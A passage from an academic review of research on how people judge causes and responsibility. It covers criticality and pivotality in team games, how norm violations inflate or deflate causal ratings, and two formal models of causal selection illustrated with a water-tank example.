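Three models fit equally well, so Gerstenberg and colleagues needed teams for which the models make different predictions. In their first experiment, 40 people recruited online judged three-person teams on a quiz show. One team won if A answered correctly or if B and C both did. The heuristic treats A as one unit and the pair as another, and gives all three players 1/2. The necessity model gives A 3/4 and B 1/3. The credit model gives A 3/5 and B 1/5, because A is pivotal in three of the five winning combinations and B in one.

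On a scale from 0 to 20, participants gave A an average of 17.18 and B 12.00, which counts against the heuristic. Across all the teams in the experiment, the necessity and credit models correlated with average ratings at 0.98 and 0.97, compared with 0.89 for the heuristic. But individual participants disagreed a lot. For 17 of the 40, a baseline that gave every player the same rating fitted better than any of the models.

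The second experiment varied the players' skill so that the necessity and credit models would predict different ratings. Seventy first-year students at University College London saw how often each player had succeeded in ten practice rounds of the dot-clicking game, and then rated each player's criticality from 0 to 10. Suppose a team needs A and at least one of B and C, and B succeeds 30 percent of the time. Under the necessity model, C's criticality is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever C's skill. Under the credit model, it depends on how likely C is to be the one who makes the win possible, so it is 0.19 if C succeeds 10 percent of the time and 0.68 if C succeeds 90 percent of the time.

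Participants did consider players' own skill. When a player had a substitute, each extra success in practice raised that player's rating by about 0.43 points, while players in AND teams got high ratings whatever their skill. The credit model correlated more strongly with the average ratings than the necessity model did (0.85 versus 0.77), and it was the best fit for 50 of the 70 participants, compared with only three for the necessity model.

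The credit model also wrongly predicts that members of an OR team are less critical if all three are good players than if all three are poor ones. In the model, good players are more likely to make each other unnecessary. Each player's predicted criticality is 0.06 if all three succeed 70 percent of the time and 0.22 if all three succeed 30 percent of the time. Participants gave about the same ratings in both cases. They may have been partly rating competence, which would raise good players' ratings.

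It is unclear why people would think only about success when they judge criticality. Participants had to say how critical a player was for the team's result, and Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that many may have taken this to mean winning because the game had a clear goal. The preference for credit over blame might be weaker when people choose between two options that each have advantages and drawbacks.

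### Combining criticality with pivotality

After rating criticality, the 40 participants in the 2013 experiment saw how various teams had performed and rated A's responsibility for the result from 0 to 100. Some comparisons kept the rule the same and changed only who succeeded. In one set, the team needed A, B and at least one of C and D to succeed. When the team lost because everyone failed, two changes would have made A pivotal, and A's average rating was 48. When B succeeded, one change would have made A pivotal, and the average was 57.55. In two other losses A was already pivotal, and the averages were 82.05 and 90.03. A's criticality was the same in all four cases, so it cannot explain the increase.

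Other comparisons kept pivotality the same and changed the rule. When A was two changes from being pivotal, participants gave A an average rating of 31.43 if the team could have won without A and 54.18 if it could not. When A was one change from being pivotal, the averages were 25.13 and 66.35. The degree of responsibility predicts no difference within either pair.

Lagnado and colleagues therefore calculate responsibility as a weighted average, apart from a constant that adjusts for the scale:

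responsibility = w × criticality + (1 − w) × pivotality

Here pivotality is 1/(1+N), and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With the heuristic as the measure of criticality, the combination correlated with the average ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for pivotality alone and 0.67 for the heuristic alone. Replacing 1/(1+N) with a plain but-for test lowered the combined correlation only to 0.89. The overall fit is therefore better evidence for including criticality than for counting changes with 1/(1+N).

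Some differences remained even when criticality and pivotality were equal. Player A was necessary and pivotal in two winning teams, but participants gave A more credit when three changes were needed to stop A from being pivotal than when one was enough (83.78 against 72.30). This supports the earlier suggestion that people also consider how secure a player's pivotal position is.

When Lagnado and Gerstenberg fitted separate weights for each participant, they found that some participants' ratings depended only on pivotality and others' only on criticality. They suggest that people may disagree about what responsibility judgments are for. In an AND team, a player who fails is pivotal if everyone else succeeds but far from pivotal if everyone else fails, and the player cannot control which happens. Someone who thinks responsibility should depend only on what a person controls therefore has a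 reason to rely on criticality, while someone who wants to explain the actual loss has a reason to consider pivotality as well.

### When everyone fails

Criticality and pivotality conflict most sharply when every member of a team fails. In an AND team of n players, each player has a criticality of 1 and a pivotality of 1/n. In an OR team the values are reversed, with a criticality of 1/n (on the heuristic) and a pivotality of 1. With four players, A could have won the game alone in the OR team, but in the AND team the three others would also have had to succeed. Participants still held A more responsible in the losing AND team than in the losing OR team, both with two players and with four.

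The weighted average gives this order only if w, the weight on criticality, is greater than 1/2. Lagnado and Gerstenberg report an average individual weight of 0.42, which reverses the order by giving 0.71 to a player in a losing two-person AND team and 0.79 to a player in a losing OR team. The model gets the order right only if people give criticality more weight in this comparison than in others. Lagnado and colleagues accept that adjustment, but they made it after seeing the ratings and do not explain when the weight should change.

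The same order appeared in other settings. Lagnado and Gerstenberg ran one version in which players gave money to a common fund, one in which they took money for themselves, and one in which parts of a machine replaced the players. In the machine version, participants rated how far a part had caused the machine to pass or fail a test. Average ratings in the three versions correlated with those in the dot-clicking game at 0.89 to 0.95. A machine part has no duties and cannot know that others depend on it, so the effect of criticality does not require a judgment that someone neglected a duty.

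In the version where players took money, everyone received a bonus unless too many players took some. Participants held a taker more responsible when one taker was enough to cancel the bonus. Lagnado and Gerstenberg conclude that criticality has to be measured by what the *good* outcome requires, and this determines how it applies to Ann and Ben. The rule for a dry floor is the reverse of the rule for an overflow, so when both workers open their valves, they are in the position of a losing AND team with the narrow drain and a losing OR team with the wide one:

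| Drain | Rule for an overflow | Ann's criticality for a dry floor | Ann's pivotality for the overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | OR | 1 | 1/2 |
| Wide | AND | 1/2 | 1 |

If people judge the tank as they judged the teams, they will hold Ann more responsible when the drain is narrow, even though by the but-for test she did not cause that overflow. Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe an experiment in which Spellman and Kincannon (2001) found a similar pattern for causation. When two people shot a third at the same time, participants rated each shooter as more of a cause if either shot was enough to kill than if both were needed. Lagnado and Gerstenberg caution that a shot that can kill by itself is presumably a better shot, which might explain the higher rating. That explanation doesn't apply to the tank, because the same amount of water comes through Ann's valve in both cases and only the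 drain is different.

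## Unusual and forbidden contributions

With the wide drain, the tank overflows only if both valves are open, so Ann and Ben are equally pivotal and equally critical. Now suppose Ann had permission to open her valve and Ben had orders to leave his shut. The equation doesn't change, and neither does either worker's pivotality or criticality. Yet in experiments with this structure, people rate the rule-breaker as more of a cause and the other person as less of one. *Plural Causes* treats the normality of the contributions as one of the two main influences on causal selection, along with the rule that connects them to the outcome.

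An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it ought not to happen. A sunny winter in Oregon, an example from Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017), violates a *statistical* norm. A *prescriptive* norm concerns how things ought to be. Someone may believe that the police ought to grant suspects certain rights without believing that they usually do. Prescriptive norms include moral rules, office policies and norms of proper functioning, such as how a valve or a kidney should work. Icard and colleagues treat both kinds of norm as contributing to a single quantity, normality, but leave open how people combine them.

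### The professor and the pens

The best-known experiment on prescriptive norms uses a story by Knobe and Fraser (2008). The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens anyway, despite the receptionist's repeated e-mail reminders. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

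Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem, and they agreed much less that the assistant did. In a later version by Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015), professors were allowed to take pens too, and participants were significantly less inclined to call Professor Smith the cause. In both versions, professors typically take pens, so the difference can't come from how unusual the action was.

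Roxborough and Cumby (2009) tested a case in which the two kinds of norm conflict. In their version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors were not allowed to but always did. Icard and colleagues report that participants still tended to name the professor, rather than the assistant, as the cause. People's moral views have a similar effect. When Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) used stories about abortion and euthanasia, participants with opposing moral views also made opposing causal judgments.

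Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, list several extensions of the result. Five-year-olds show the effect in a simplified version of the story, and adults show it for omissions as well as actions. People also reason in reverse, inferring which norms applied when they hear that something caused an outcome.

### When the outcome needs both contributions

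The pen story illustrates *abnormal inflation*. When an outcome needs two contributions, people judge one of them more causal if it is abnormal than if it is normal. The same happens when a contribution is statistically unusual. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a lit match, but people rarely say that the oxygen caused the fire, presumably because the air always contains it.

Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) measured the effect in *Causal superseding* with a story about a pair of bookends. Sue buys the left one from an antique store. In one version Bill buys the right one from a friend, and in the other he steals it from the friend. Sixty people each read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each character caused the two of them to own the pair. Bill's average rating was 4.80 when he bought his bookend and 5.97 when he stole it.

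Sue did the same thing in both versions, but her average fell from 4.40 to 3.37 when Bill was a thief. Kominsky and colleagues call this *supersession*, meaning that a contribution seems less causal because another needed contribution was abnormal. Their legal example is Carter v. Towne, an 1870 case in which the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Negligence is a different factor from the one in earlier psychological studies, which had found that a second person's *voluntary* act weakens the perceived link between the first person and a harm.

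In the bookend experiment, owning the pair was supposed to be a neutral outcome, but participants thought it much worse when Bill had stolen his half, so they may have been looking for someone to blame. Kominsky and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 120 people, that varied the outcome independently of the violation. Billy and Suzy open a central computer at the same moment, which unexpectedly deletes some e-mails. The e-mails contain either dangerous viruses or important customer information, and Billy either has permission to use the computer at that hour or does not. Suzy's average rating was 4.12 when Billy had permission and 2.13 when he didn't. Even when the deletion was lucky because the e-mails contained viruses, Billy's violation lowered her rating from 4.27 to 2.90.

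Two further experiments varied the causal structure. In one, a motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy enter a room together. Suzy is always supposed to be there, and Billy either is too or has orders to stay away. For some participants the detector needed two people, and for others one was enough. The other experiment replaced the two people with chance events. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time, getting heads and a 12. In some versions he needed a total above 2, which has a probability of 35/36, and in others a total above 11, which has a probability of 1/36. He won either if both the coin and the dice succeeded or if at least one did. Participants rated only Suzy or the coin, whose own normality never changed:

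| Contribution rated | Rule | Other contribution normal | Other contribution abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's arrival | AND | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy's arrival | OR | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| The coin flip | AND | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| The coin flip | OR | 4.27 | 4.46 |

Supersession was large under the AND rule and absent under the OR rule. Kominsky and colleagues had predicted this from the idea that people ask whether a contribution would still have been enough to produce the outcome if events had gone more normally. If Billy had stayed away as ordered, Suzy alone would not have set off a detector that needs two people, but she would have set off one that needs only one person.

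### When either contribution is enough

These experiments did not test what happens to the rule-breaker's own rating under the OR rule. Icard and colleagues derived a prediction for this case from a more general account, the *necessity-sufficiency model*. People judge a contribution by imagining possibilities, according to the model, and norms affect which ones they imagine. Sometimes they imagine that the contribution did not happen and ask whether it was necessary. At other times they imagine that it did happen while other things varied, and ask whether it was sufficient. People tend to imagine normal events, so if an action was forbidden, they more often imagine its absence.

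Suppose Ben had orders to leave his valve shut. People then mostly imagine it shut and ask whether the floor stays dry. With the wide drain it does, so Ben's contribution passes this test and his rating goes up. His contribution fails with the narrow drain because Ann's water still floods the floor. It would have passed if people had imagined his valve open, since one open valve is enough to flood the floor. A forbidden contribution should therefore seem *less* causal than a permitted one when either person's contribution is enough on its own. Icard and colleagues call this *abnormal deflation* and know of no earlier work that considered it.

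They tested the prediction in two experiments, each with 480 people recruited online. Every participant read one story and rated how far the contributor whose normality varied had caused the outcome. The first experiment used the motion detector and three new stories, about a collapsing bridge, a computer network and a car that needed starting, and Billy either did or did not break a rule. The second varied how likely the contribution was. After removing people who failed comprehension checks, Icard and colleagues had 426 and 370 participants. The averages, on the same seven-point scale, were as follows:

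| Type of norm | AND, normal | AND, abnormal | OR, normal | OR, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Statistical | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Both kinds of norm produced the reversal. The drop under the OR rule was smaller than the rise under the AND rule, especially for prescriptive norms (0.93 points against 2.24), but the drop did not differ significantly between stories.

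If these results carry over to the tank, Ben's orders will raise his causal rating with the wide drain and lower it with the narrow drain. They will also lower Ann's rating with the wide drain, but should not affect it with the narrow one.

### Two people who break the rules

Evidence counts against the explanation that people have a fixed amount of causation to distribute, so that Sue loses what Bill gains. In the OR cases, Billy's rating falls without Suzy's rising. Gill and colleagues found more evidence against it by varying both people's behavior under the AND rule.

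Their first experiment had 1,000 participants and five stories, including versions of the pen and motion detector stories. In a new story, two library patrons, Sam and Brook, take the last two copies of a popular book. Each either checks the book out properly or, because of unpaid late fees, slips it into his bag. Participants rated only Sam.

Breaking a rule raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points when Brook behaved properly and by 2.75 points when Brook also broke a rule. Brook's violation lowered Sam's rating by 0.88 points if Sam had behaved properly, but by only 0.43 if Sam had broken a rule. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts this pattern. Under the AND rule, Brook's behavior matters only when people imagine Sam taking the book and ask whether that was enough. If Sam stole the book, they more often imagine him leaving it on the shelf, and then a copy remains whatever Brook does.

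The two ratings do not have a fixed total, because one person's gain does not equal the other's loss. When Brook has stolen a book, a theft by Sam raises Sam's rating by 2.75 points but, by symmetry, lowers Brook's by only 0.43. Sam also gains more when Brook has stolen than when Brook hasn't, so with a fixed total Brook would lose more in that case, but he actually loses less.

The interaction is small, less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and the confidence intervals for the separate effects overlapped slightly. Gill and colleagues found it again with 3,000 people and stories about malfunctioning parts. In one story, a machine buzzes if a red wire and a black wire touch its battery at the same time. Participants rated the red wire's responsibility for the sound by saying how much they agreed that the machine buzzed because that wire touched the battery. Misplacing the red wire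 raised its rating by 1.55 points if the black wire was also in the wrong place and by 0.98 if it wasn't. Gill and colleagues excluded another 2,060 people for failing an attention check or sharing an internet address with another participant.

### Actions and inactions

People can also contribute by doing nothing. Ann might find her valve already open and leave it open. People usually rate such inactions as less causal than actions with the same result, which psychologists call the *action effect*. One explanation is that only actions transfer force or energy to the outcome. But people also find it easier to imagine someone refraining from an action they took than performing one they omitted, so the effect may have the same source as abnormal inflation.

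Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, saw that overdetermined cases, where either contribution alone is enough, could distinguish between the two explanations. If ratings depend on force, people should always rate inactions lower than actions. If people usually rate actions higher because they can more easily imagine them not happening, they should rate inactions higher in overdetermined cases.

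In one of their stories, Ned's motorboat starts when he turns the key if the motor is in the lock position. He either finds the motor out of position and moves it into place, or finds it in position and leaves it alone. Across this and two similar stories, 806 participants rated the action 6.25 out of 7 on average and the inaction 5.75. Another 806 people read versions in which a second condition, such as the gear being in neutral, was also met and would have been enough on its own. The average rating fell to 2.72 for the action, but only to 4.11 for the inaction.

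Henne and colleagues then compared the structures directly, using three new stories and 1,695 participants. When the outcome needed both factors, the average rating was 6.25 for actions and 5.51 for inactions. When either factor was enough, it was 4.50 for inactions and 3.26 for actions. They call this the *reverse action effect*, and a theory based only on force does not predict it.

The motorboat result may have another explanation, though. In the action version, the gear is already in neutral before Ned touches the motor, so readers may give his action a low rating because it came too late to matter. This objection doesn't apply to abnormal deflation in the motion-detector story, because Billy and Suzy arrive at the same time.

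### Are people judging causes or blame?

Psychologists disagree about why participants give a rule-breaker a higher rating. On the counterfactual account, norms change which alternatives people consider, and this affects causal judgment itself. Independent evidence supports the first step. When people imagine how events could have gone differently, they tend to replace unlikely events with likely ones and bad actions with good ones.

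Other researchers think the ratings reflect blame or responsibility. Alicke, Rose and Bloom (2011) argue that people who want to blame someone exaggerate that person's causal role. Sytsma and colleagues hold that ordinary speakers use "cause" in a sense that already includes responsibility. Samland and Waldmann (2016) suggest that participants think the experimenter is asking who is accountable.

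The last two views make the wording of the question especially important. *Mutual entailment between causation and responsibility* describes a common philosophical view that being responsible for an outcome requires having caused it, but that someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it. If participants instead take "caused" to mean "is responsible for", two people could agree about what Ben's valve did and still give him different ratings.

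Abnormal deflation is the biggest difficulty for all these views, because a person who breaks a rule gets a *lower* rating than someone who does the same thing with permission. A defender can't explain Billy's lower rating when he breaks the rule by saying that he isn't to blame for setting off the detector because Suzy would have set it off anyway. She would also have set it off in the version where he has permission.

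Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, also examined causal structure. They asked participants about causes and about whether it was relevant to consider how things could have gone differently. The relationship between the two answers depended on the causal structure, as counterfactual accounts predict. A general tendency to give blameworthy people high ratings would not by itself produce that dependence.

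Whether an outcome is good or bad, and whether it has happened yet, matter less than a simple blame account would suggest. People who blame Billy for a bad outcome might want to clear Suzy, but supersession also occurred when the outcome was the deletion of viruses, which she would not need to be cleared of. Gill and colleagues cite evidence that norms also affect judgments about what will cause a future outcome. This weakens the idea that people distort the facts to justify blame for a harm. It is less of a problem for Sytsma's view, since people can sensibly ask who will be responsible for a future event.

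Whether the outcome is good or bad still has some influence. In Icard and colleagues' first experiment, inflation was weaker in the one story with a good outcome, in which a theft helps to get a car started. They suggest that participants may have been reluctant to credit a thief with something good, so motivation may contribute to the effect without fully explaining it. *The good, the bad, and the timely* separated the wrongness of breaking a rule from the badness of the result, and found that a bad result can affect causal selection even when the people involved could not have foreseen it. A theory based only on norm-breaking cannot explain this, and it is hard to justify blaming people for what they could not foresee.

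### Objects and chance events

Supersession was as clear with Alex's coin and dice, which cannot deserve blame, as it was with Billy and Suzy. Samland and Waldmann propose a separate explanation for statistical norms. They had found that a moral violation changed causal ratings of the person who committed it, but not of the object that person used. This fits their view that participants take a question about a person to be about moral responsibility, and a question about an object to be about its physical contribution.

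Phillips and Kominsky (2017) replied in *Causation and norms of proper functioning* that objects have norms of their own. In one of their experiments, Professor Smith and an assistant each pull a lever on a vending machine, and a student later can't get a pencil for a test. In one version, the professor breaks a rule by taking a pencil. In another, he properly asks for an eraser, but his lever malfunctions and also produces a broken pencil. The third version contains no violation. After comprehension checks, 258 of the 403 participants remained.

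When the professor broke the rule, participants favored him over the assistant as the cause, but did not similarly favor his lever over the assistant's. When the lever malfunctioned, they favored the lever but not the professor. The story described the malfunction as frequent, and participants rated it as likely, so rarity does not explain the result. Participants' judgments of which alternatives were relevant followed the same pattern.

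Moral responsibility cannot explain the lever's rating. A defender of Sytsma's view could reply that people call a faulty brake "responsible" for a crash without meaning that the brake did something immoral. This reply makes the view harder to refute, but it also removes much of the difference between responsibility and causation. The defender would then need to explain why a faulty part is less responsible when either part is enough. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, list other judgments that norm violations influence, including those about intentional action, freedom and happiness. An ambiguity in "cause" would not explain these effects, because the judgments have little to do with that word.

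### What the agent knew

Samland and Waldmann's best evidence concerns what a contributor knows. In their story, Tom employs two gardeners, Alex and Benni, who look after some of his plants together. Tom has read that using more than one fertilizer can harm plants, so he wants both men to use the same one. Alex uses it, Benni uses another, and the plants they share dry up. Benni chooses the wrong fertilizer deliberately in one version and picks it up by accident in another. In other versions, Tom forgot to tell him about the rule, or Alex lied to him about it to get him into trouble.

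The same chemical reaches the plants in every version, but Benni's state of mind affected how people judged his causal role. We would expect this if participants were judging responsibility, since ignorance and being deceived are good excuses. A theory based only on whether Benni broke the rule does not obviously predict this difference.

Phillips and Kominsky repeated the experiment and also asked whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener could have done differently. They analyzed the answers of 439 people, who always answered this question before the one about causes. Benni's state of mind affected both answers in much the same way. The correlation between the two answers was 0.65 when the questions were about the gardeners and 0.28 when they were about the fertilizers.

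Phillips and Kominsky conclude that knowledge affects causal judgment by changing which alternatives people find relevant. But asking whether it is relevant to consider what Benni could have done differently sounds a lot like asking whether he was at fault. If participants understood the question that way, the correlation would also support the blame-based explanation. Defenders of the counterfactual account need to explain, without appealing to blame, why people find alternatives to an innocent mistake less relevant.

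A third experiment by Phillips and Kominsky gives better evidence about the direction of influence, because they changed what people imagined without adding a violation. Participants read the vending-machine story in which everyone follows the rules and both levers work. Some had to describe a way in which the professor might not have taken a pencil, and others a way in which his lever might not have produced one. A third group simply described the story. Everyone then rated the professor and the lever from 0 to 100:

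| What participants described | Professor | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| The story as it happened | 18.22 | 8.62 |
| An alternative to the professor's action | 32.99 | 10.05 |
| An alternative to the lever's operation | 24.43 | 20.11 |

Each prompt mainly raised the rating of whatever participants had imagined differently. The prompt about the professor may have raised his rating by hinting that he should have acted differently, but this explanation is less plausible for the lever. The average ratings stayed well below the middle of the scale, so imagining an alternative did not persuade most people that the professor or the lever had caused the problem.

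### What remains unexplained

Blame-based accounts still need to explain abnormal deflation, the reverse action effect and the disappearance of supersession under the OR rule. They might explain Gill and colleagues' interaction more easily, because nobody has tested whether blame shows the same pattern. If Sam's theft adds more blame when Brook is also a thief, the interaction would not favor either side.

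The counterfactual account has trouble explaining judgments about actions and inactions. Henne and colleagues repeated their first two experiments and also measured how relevant participants found the alternatives. The action effect and its reversal both appeared again, but participants did not rate alternatives to actions as more relevant than alternatives to inactions, and relevance did not account for the action effect. People may imagine alternatives without being able to report which ones influenced them. If so, the account could still be right, but answers to direct questions about relevance would be weaker evidence for it in the case of the gardeners.

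Both sides must also explain why the format of an experiment matters. Gill and colleagues found no interaction when they reanalyzed data from Morris and colleagues, who gave participants explicit probabilities instead of stories about rule-breaking. Other studies asked people to infer causal relationships and randomly assigned them to read a story or see numerical information. Prescriptive norms seemed to matter only for those who read a story. Samland and Waldmann can say that a story about rules makes people think the question is about accountability. Defenders of the counterfactual account can say that people treat the numerical version as a mathematical puzzle and stop judging causes as they ordinarily would.

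## Two formal models of choosing among causes

Suppose Ann opens her valve on 10 percent of days and Ben opens his on 90 percent. Today both valves are open and the tank overflows. If people judge the tank as they judge the stories about unusual and forbidden contributions, they will rate Ann as more of a cause when the drain is wide, and Ben as more of a cause when it is narrow. Two formal models predict this reversal and quantify it. Both assume people imagine many ways the day could have gone. In the necessity-sufficiency model, people then ask whether a valve was necessary and sufficient for the overflow. In the counterfactual effect size model, they judge how strongly the valve being open correlates with the overflow across the imagined days.

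Neither model determines which events are causes. Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, assume that people have already identified the causes and only need to rank them. This assumption matters in cases of preemption, such as when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's throw is still correlated with the bottle breaking across imagined situations, so correlation alone would give him some of the credit.

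### Sampling other ways the day could have gone

To imagine a day, a person picks a position for each valve and works out from the drain whether the tank overflows. The simplest assumption is that people imagine each valve open as often as it really is. If Ann and Ben act independently, the four possible days then come up in these proportions:

| Ann's valve | Ben's valve | Share of imagined days | Wide drain (AND) | Narrow drain (OR) |
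|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | overflow | overflow |
| open | shut | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | no overflow | overflow |
| shut | open | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | no overflow | overflow |
| shut | shut | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | no overflow | no overflow |

These proportions ignore what happened today. When people think about how an event could have turned out differently, they usually stay closer to the facts. Quillien and Lucas therefore adopt a rule that Lucas and Kemp developed to predict how people answer "what if" questions. For each valve, people keep the actual position with probability s, and otherwise pick a position according to its usual frequency. If a valve was open today, the probability of imagining it open is

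s + (1 − s) × usual frequency

The number s is called *stability*. At s = 0, people sample from the usual frequencies alone, as in the table. At s = 1, every imagined day is the same as today. At s = 0.5, they imagine Ann's valve open 55 percent of the time and Ben's 95 percent.

People also tend to imagine others following the rules, so Ann's 10 percent could instead represent an order to leave her valve shut. But neither model specifies how much an order lowers that probability, so the most precise tests use games of chance, in which the experimenter sets the probabilities.

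### Scoring by necessity and sufficiency

Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, describe the necessity-sufficiency model as a procedure. To score Ann, first sample a position for her valve. If it comes up shut, leave Ben's valve as it actually was and check whether the floor stays dry. This tests whether her contribution was necessary. If her valve comes up open, forget what Ben actually did, sample a position for his valve and check whether the tank overflows. This tests whether her contribution was sufficient. After many repetitions, Ann's score is the share of tests that her contribution passed, which approaches

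(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

where p is the probability of imagining her valve open.

With the wide drain, Ann's contribution is certain to pass the necessity test, because Ben's water alone does not flood the floor. Her sufficiency is the probability that Ben's valve is open, which is 0.9. The same reasoning gives Ben a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.1. Sampling from the usual frequencies alone, their scores are:

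Ann: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

Ben: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

With the narrow drain, neither contribution was necessary, because the other valve was open too, but each was sufficient:

Ann: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

Ben: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90

Quillien and Lucas use a slightly different definition of sufficiency. They consider only imagined days on which Ann's valve is shut and the floor is dry, and ask how often opening her valve would cause an overflow. For two independent valves, this definition gives the same four scores.

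### Scoring by correlation

Quillien (2020) introduced the counterfactual effect size model. For each sampled day, the model creates a twin day on which only Ann's valve is set again at random, and measures how much the overflow changes. Ann's score is the average change, adjusted for how much the valve and the overflow each vary. When nothing influences both the valve and the overflow, her score equals the correlation between them across the sampled days.

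The model is based on the idea that people look for causes that would make a difference in many circumstances. A forest fire needs oxygen, but most imagined forests have oxygen and no fire, so oxygen is only weakly correlated with fire. A lightning strike would make a difference in far more of those forests.

The correlation between Ann's valve and the overflow is

[P(Ann open and overflow) − P(Ann open) × P(overflow)] / √[P(Ann open) × P(Ann shut) × P(overflow) × P(no overflow)]

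With the wide drain, the table gives a probability of overflow of 0.09. The bottom of the fraction is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.91), or about 0.086, and it is the same for Ben. The scores are:

Ann: (0.09 − 0.1 × 0.09) / 0.086 = 0.081 / 0.086 ≈ 0.94

Ben: (0.09 − 0.9 × 0.09) / 0.086 = 0.009 / 0.086 ≈ 0.10

With the narrow drain, the probability of overflow is 0.91, which leaves the bottom of the fraction unchanged. Whenever either worker opens a valve the tank overflows, so the scores are:

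Ann: (0.1 − 0.1 × 0.91) / 0.086 = 0.009 / 0.086 ≈ 0.10

Ben: (0.9 − 0.9 × 0.91) / 0.086 = 0.081 / 0.086 ≈ 0.94

| Model | Ann, AND | Ben, AND | Ann, OR | Ben, OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity-sufficiency | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Effect size | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Imagining alternatives that stay closer to what happened changes the sizes of these scores but not their order. If s is 0.73, a value that fitted some later experiments well, the effect size model gives Ann 0.95 and Ben 0.28 under AND, and Ann 0.14 and Ben 0.49 under OR.

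The models give nearly the same results here, but under the OR rule the necessity-sufficiency score depends only on a worker's own probability, while the effect size score also depends on the other worker's. If Ben also opened his valve on only 10 percent of days, Ann's necessity-sufficiency score would still be 0.10. Her effect size score would rise from 0.10 to 0.69, because on most days nobody else would be flooding the floor.

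### A hundred versions of the same game

In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested how causal ratings change as the probabilities of both causes vary. In their game, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes without looking. In one experiment, he needs both green from the left box and blue from the right to win a dollar. In the other, either one is enough. In every case he draws both the green and the blue ball. Pictures of the boxes showed participants how likely each draw had been, from 10 percent to 100 percent in steps of ten, which gave a hundred combinations for each rule. Participants then rated how much they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win.

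The AND experiment had 999 participants and the OR experiment had 1,013. Most participants rated five combinations. Under AND, ratings of the green ball rose as green became rarer and fell as blue became rarer, as in the earlier experiments on abnormal inflation and supersession. Under OR, ratings of the green ball fell as green became rarer, which is abnormal deflation.

One of two surprises in the ratings was that, under OR, people rated the green ball as less causal when the blue ball was more likely. Earlier studies had found no effect under OR. Morris and colleagues call this *reverse supersession*. It was small and came mostly from cases in which drawing blue was certain.

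Ratings also shifted unexpectedly when one ball was certain. Under AND, when green was certain, its average rating fell to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the trend at lower probabilities implied a rating between 0.41 and 0.44. When blue was certain, green's rating jumped to 0.70, well above the expected 0.53 to 0.55. Under both rules, once either ball was certain, the probability of the other mostly stopped mattering.

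Morris and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that people may treat something that is always present, like oxygen, as a background condition instead of a cause. But participants still gave events that were certain to happen some credit under AND, and a lot under OR. The second is that people tend to treat the step from 90 to 100 percent as bigger than other steps of the same size, which could explain the jumps. Neither explains why one ball's certainty makes the other ball's probability irrelevant.

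The effect size model can explain the pattern under AND. If Ben's valve is always open and the drain is wide, the tank overflows exactly when Ann opens her valve, so the correlation between the two is perfect whether she opens it on 10 percent of days or 90 percent. If Ann's valve is always open, it can't help explain why the tank overflows on some days and not others, however often Ben opens his. The necessity-sufficiency model matches only half of this pattern. It gives Ann a score of 1 whenever Ben's valve is certain to be open. But when Ann's valve is certain to be open, her score equals the probability that Ben's is open, so the model predicts the strongest supersession in the case where Morris and colleagues found almost none.

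Morris and colleagues compared several models, but not the effect size model, which appeared the following year. Under AND, the necessity-sufficiency model's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the average ratings. An older measure, the amount by which a cause raises the probability of the outcome, did equally well. Under OR, the necessity-sufficiency model fitted best, with a correlation of 0.64. When Quillien added the effect size model to the comparison, it fitted the AND ratings better than any other model. Under OR, it tied with the necessity-sufficiency model, but only after he rescaled each ball's score relative to the other's.

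The formulas suggest why the effect size model does less well under OR. The model correctly predicts reverse supersession but greatly overstates its strength. In the example above, Ann's score rises from 0.10 to 0.69 if Ben's probability drops from 90 to 10 percent. If Ann's own probability instead rises from 10 to 90 percent while Ben's stays at 90, her score reaches only 0.30. In the experiment, however, green's own probability had about twice as much influence as blue's.

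Reading the scores as absolute amounts of causation is also a problem. When Joe is certain to draw blue and either ball is enough to win, he wins in every imagined round. A correlation with an outcome that never varies is undefined, yet participants gave the green ball an average rating of 0.64. Researchers usually test whether a model's scores rise and fall with people's ratings within one experiment, which provides little information about the level of the ratings.

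### Games on which the models disagree

Quillien and Lucas refitted both models to nine sets of existing data, including the Morris ratings and people's judgments of which states had caused Joe Biden's victory in 2020. Neither model fitted these data clearly better than the other. The effect size model also fitted the blame and responsibility ratings from the cooking show and the dot-clicking game slightly better than the combination of pivotality and criticality did. In the largest set of such ratings, from the 2013 experiment on criticality, the effect size model's prediction error was 0.48, compared with 0.51 for the combination.

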